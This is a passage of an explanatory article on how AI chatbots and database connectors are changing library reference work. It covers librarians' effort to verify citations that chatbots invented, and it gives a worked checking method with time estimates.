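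Some searches failed in less obvious ways. Singley asked about *No Other Land*, a documentary by Palestinian and Israeli directors, and got errors for most of the directors and inaccurate guesses about the film. Singley leaves open whether the cause was a filter or a shortage of academic writing on a recent film.

### Connecting a chatbot to the library

Database companies are also connecting their collections to the chatbots that people already use. Most of these connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for tool calls. Tay explains in *MCP Servers and Academic Search* that each chatbot used to need separate code for each source. Connecting five chatbots to 20 databases would have required 100 pieces of code. With a shared format, each chatbot and each database needs only one, or 25 in total.

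EBSCO's *Make Trusted Content Work in AI Environments* describes two versions of its connector. Bridge Results gives the chatbot links to follow, while Bridge Answers lets it write an answer from EBSCO's content. Both check that the user's library subscribes. Price (2026), in *Scholarly Publishing*, reports that Silverchair, which runs websites for scholarly publishers, launched a connector for ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity in February. Research Information's *Clarivate launches Nexus Connect to bring library resources into AI chat environments* describes a product that would let a student search the university library from a chatbot, open an article or reserve a printed book. Five universities were due to try it first.

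Some connectors help with checking. Third Iron's *Claude Enterprise and LibKey MCP (Beta)* describes one that flags retracted articles and catches invented identifiers so the model can look for the right link. These descriptions come from the vendors, and none includes an error rate.

The fullest independent trial is by Tay (2026), in *What Changes When an LLM agent Searches Your Library Catalogue?*. He connected a chatbot to his university's Primo and retried failed searches for databases. For "autism", Primo's own natural language search added synonyms such as "autistic disorder" and still found nothing, because database descriptions aren't that detailed. The chatbot tried "psychology", "medicine" and "special education" and found PsycINFO, a psychology database. When someone wanted a database that the library didn't have, the chatbot suggested alternatives.

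A small, cheap model gave nearly the same results as a stronger one, which Tay had expected to do much better. He credits the chance to search again after a failure and the general knowledge that even small models have. A chatbot with a plain list of the library's databases could also reproduce most of the results.

Tay chose the examples himself, and he discloses that he sits on a Clarivate advisory council. He notes that the connector uses ordinary software to fetch the records, so an invented database is unlikely, but the model still writes the final answer and nothing forces it to keep to the records. The model may also overlook databases that are rarely mentioned on the web. Tay would still send people to a specialist librarian for a question such as which finance database has a certain variable for certain companies from 2005 to 2020.

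### Requests for works that don't exist

Many people use a chatbot first and bring the result to a librarian. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia estimates that generative AI writes about 15% of the reference questions her staff receive (Paul, *Librarians can't keep up with bad AI*). This estimate is for one institution, and only some of those questions ask for invented works.

Searching for an invented work takes longer than searching for a real one because there is no clear point at which to stop. Falls says it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist. Emilia Marcyk, head of reference at Michigan State University Libraries, agrees in WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references*. She can't prove that an article is imaginary, so she tells people where it would appear if it were real and that it isn't there. Before ChatGPT, she could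 be fairly sure that any citation she received referred to something that existed.

*How Much Can You Trust AI?*, from the Encyclopedia of Arkansas, describes a typical case. A reader insisted that one of the encyclopedia's entries cited a particular newspaper article about a robber. A staff member searched two large newspaper archives without finding the article, and noticed that the robber would have been nine years old. The reader mentioned only afterwards that the source was ChatGPT.

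Librarians can't dismiss every odd reference as an AI invention, however. Ojala (2026), in *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem*, recalls "O. Uplavici", the supposed author of an 1887 paper on dysentery. The name was the paper's Czech title, "About Dysentery", and the mistake wasn't corrected until 1938. Anyone who had given up after finding no such person would have missed a real paper by Jaroslav Hlava.

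In August 2026 the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA) published *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?*, in which Jinio and Lastimosa (2026) conclude that AI is shifting librarians' work towards checking and correcting plausible falsehoods. Their evidence is 19 comments on Reddit threads that the researchers started. The comments show that the problem occurs in several kinds of library, but not how common it is or how many hours it takes, because people with a complaint are more likely to reply to such threads.

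### Checking one answer

Suppose someone shows a librarian a chatbot's answer that a city had about 43,000 people in 1963, with a citation to a census report. It makes sense to check the claim that answers the question before any of the details around it, in four steps:

1. **Existence.** Search for the exact title in the catalogue, then in the publisher's own list. Ojala warns that invented references can turn up in Google Scholar, so a match there proves little. If the title fails, try the author, date and page numbers separately, since a real work may lie behind a garbled reference.
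2. **Support.** Open the report and find the row for the city. Check that it gives 40,000 for 1960 and 50,000 for 1970, then redo the arithmetic.
3. **Date.** Check which year each figure describes, whether a later edition corrected it, and whether the city limits moved in between. For a journal article, check for a retraction.
4. **A second independent source.** A newspaper that copied the census adds nothing. An estimate that the state made in 1963 from births, deaths and school enrolment would be real confirmation.

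Ojala calls checking time-consuming but gives no measured times, so an estimate has to rest on guesses. Suppose a librarian needs 2 minutes to find a real work and 20 minutes to give up on an invented one. If *r* is the share of references that are invented, the average time per reference is

2 × (1 − *r*) + 20 × *r* = 2 + 18 × *r*

Checking ten references takes 25 minutes if 3% are invented, which is about the best rate in the earlier tests of chatbots with search. It takes 101 minutes if 45% are invented, the rate for one older model without search. Invented works account for only about 6 of the 25 minutes, but 90 of the 101. It therefore helps to ask at the start whether a reference came from a chatbot, and whether the chatbot had searched for it.

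The remaining steps apply mainly to the central claim. If it takes 5 minutes to read the source, 2 to check dates and 10 to find independent confirmation, the whole check, including the earlier steps, takes about 19 minutes when the cited work is real. A library could replace these guesses with measured times by timing 50 checks.

### What the profession asks for

The duty of accuracy in the American Library Association's code of ethics applies whatever tool a librarian uses. In its 2020 statement on AI, IFLA asks libraries to help users understand the technology and to buy products that meet legal and ethical standards for privacy and accessibility. Neither document sets a maximum acceptable error rate for a tool, so each library has to choose its own.

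Some universities have settled for careful wording. The provost's office at the University of Manitoba recommended presenting Primo's assistant as available but not endorsed over other methods, according to the university's *Implementation of Primo Research Assistant* (2025). But the library made it the first item in the top menu, which many students will surely take as an endorsement. Leiden tells students to cite any AI tool they use and never to copy its text into their work. Singapore Management University advises researchers who need to find every relevant paper to keep using conventional databases as well.

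Kong (2026), in *When search starts answering*, argues that people's trust in a library's collection doesn't automatically extend to a machine that interprets it, so libraries must show users where to question the answers. For Primo's assistant, a library could do this with one sentence above the search box: "This tool reads abstracts only and does not search news, Elsevier or JSTOR."

### Less work or different work

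Supporters expect these tools to save time, and the Clemson librarian makes that case for researchers. If chatbots answered simple questions, librarians would have more time for hard ones. But even a perfect chatbot that answered every short factual question would leave most of the work. Such questions made up 31% of the queries in Radford and Connaway's 2010 chat transcripts and 11.3% of those in Whitlatch's academic libraries. Tay's trial suggests that AI could also take over some advice on where to search, which would save more time.

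The evidence that labour is moving to verification consists of estimates and anecdotes, but they come from several institutions and agree with one another. They are also one-sided, which is hard to avoid because someone who gets a good answer from a chatbot never contacts the library. Librarians mostly see the failures, so their experience is good evidence of what reaches the desk but poor evidence of how often chatbots fail.

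Both views can be right, because chatbots can save patrons time while making more work for librarians. Suppose chatbots now answer 20 short questions a week that each used to take a librarian 5 minutes. That frees 100 minutes. If the library also receives five requests a week for works that chatbots invented, and spends 20 minutes on each, its staff save no time, although 20 people got their answers sooner. A library could make the same calculation with its own numbers by recording how long each question took and whether AI was involved.

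Falls expects the Library of Virginia to limit the time its staff spend verifying information. A limit would keep searches for invented records from taking staff time from other work, but it would also end some searches for real records that are hard to find.
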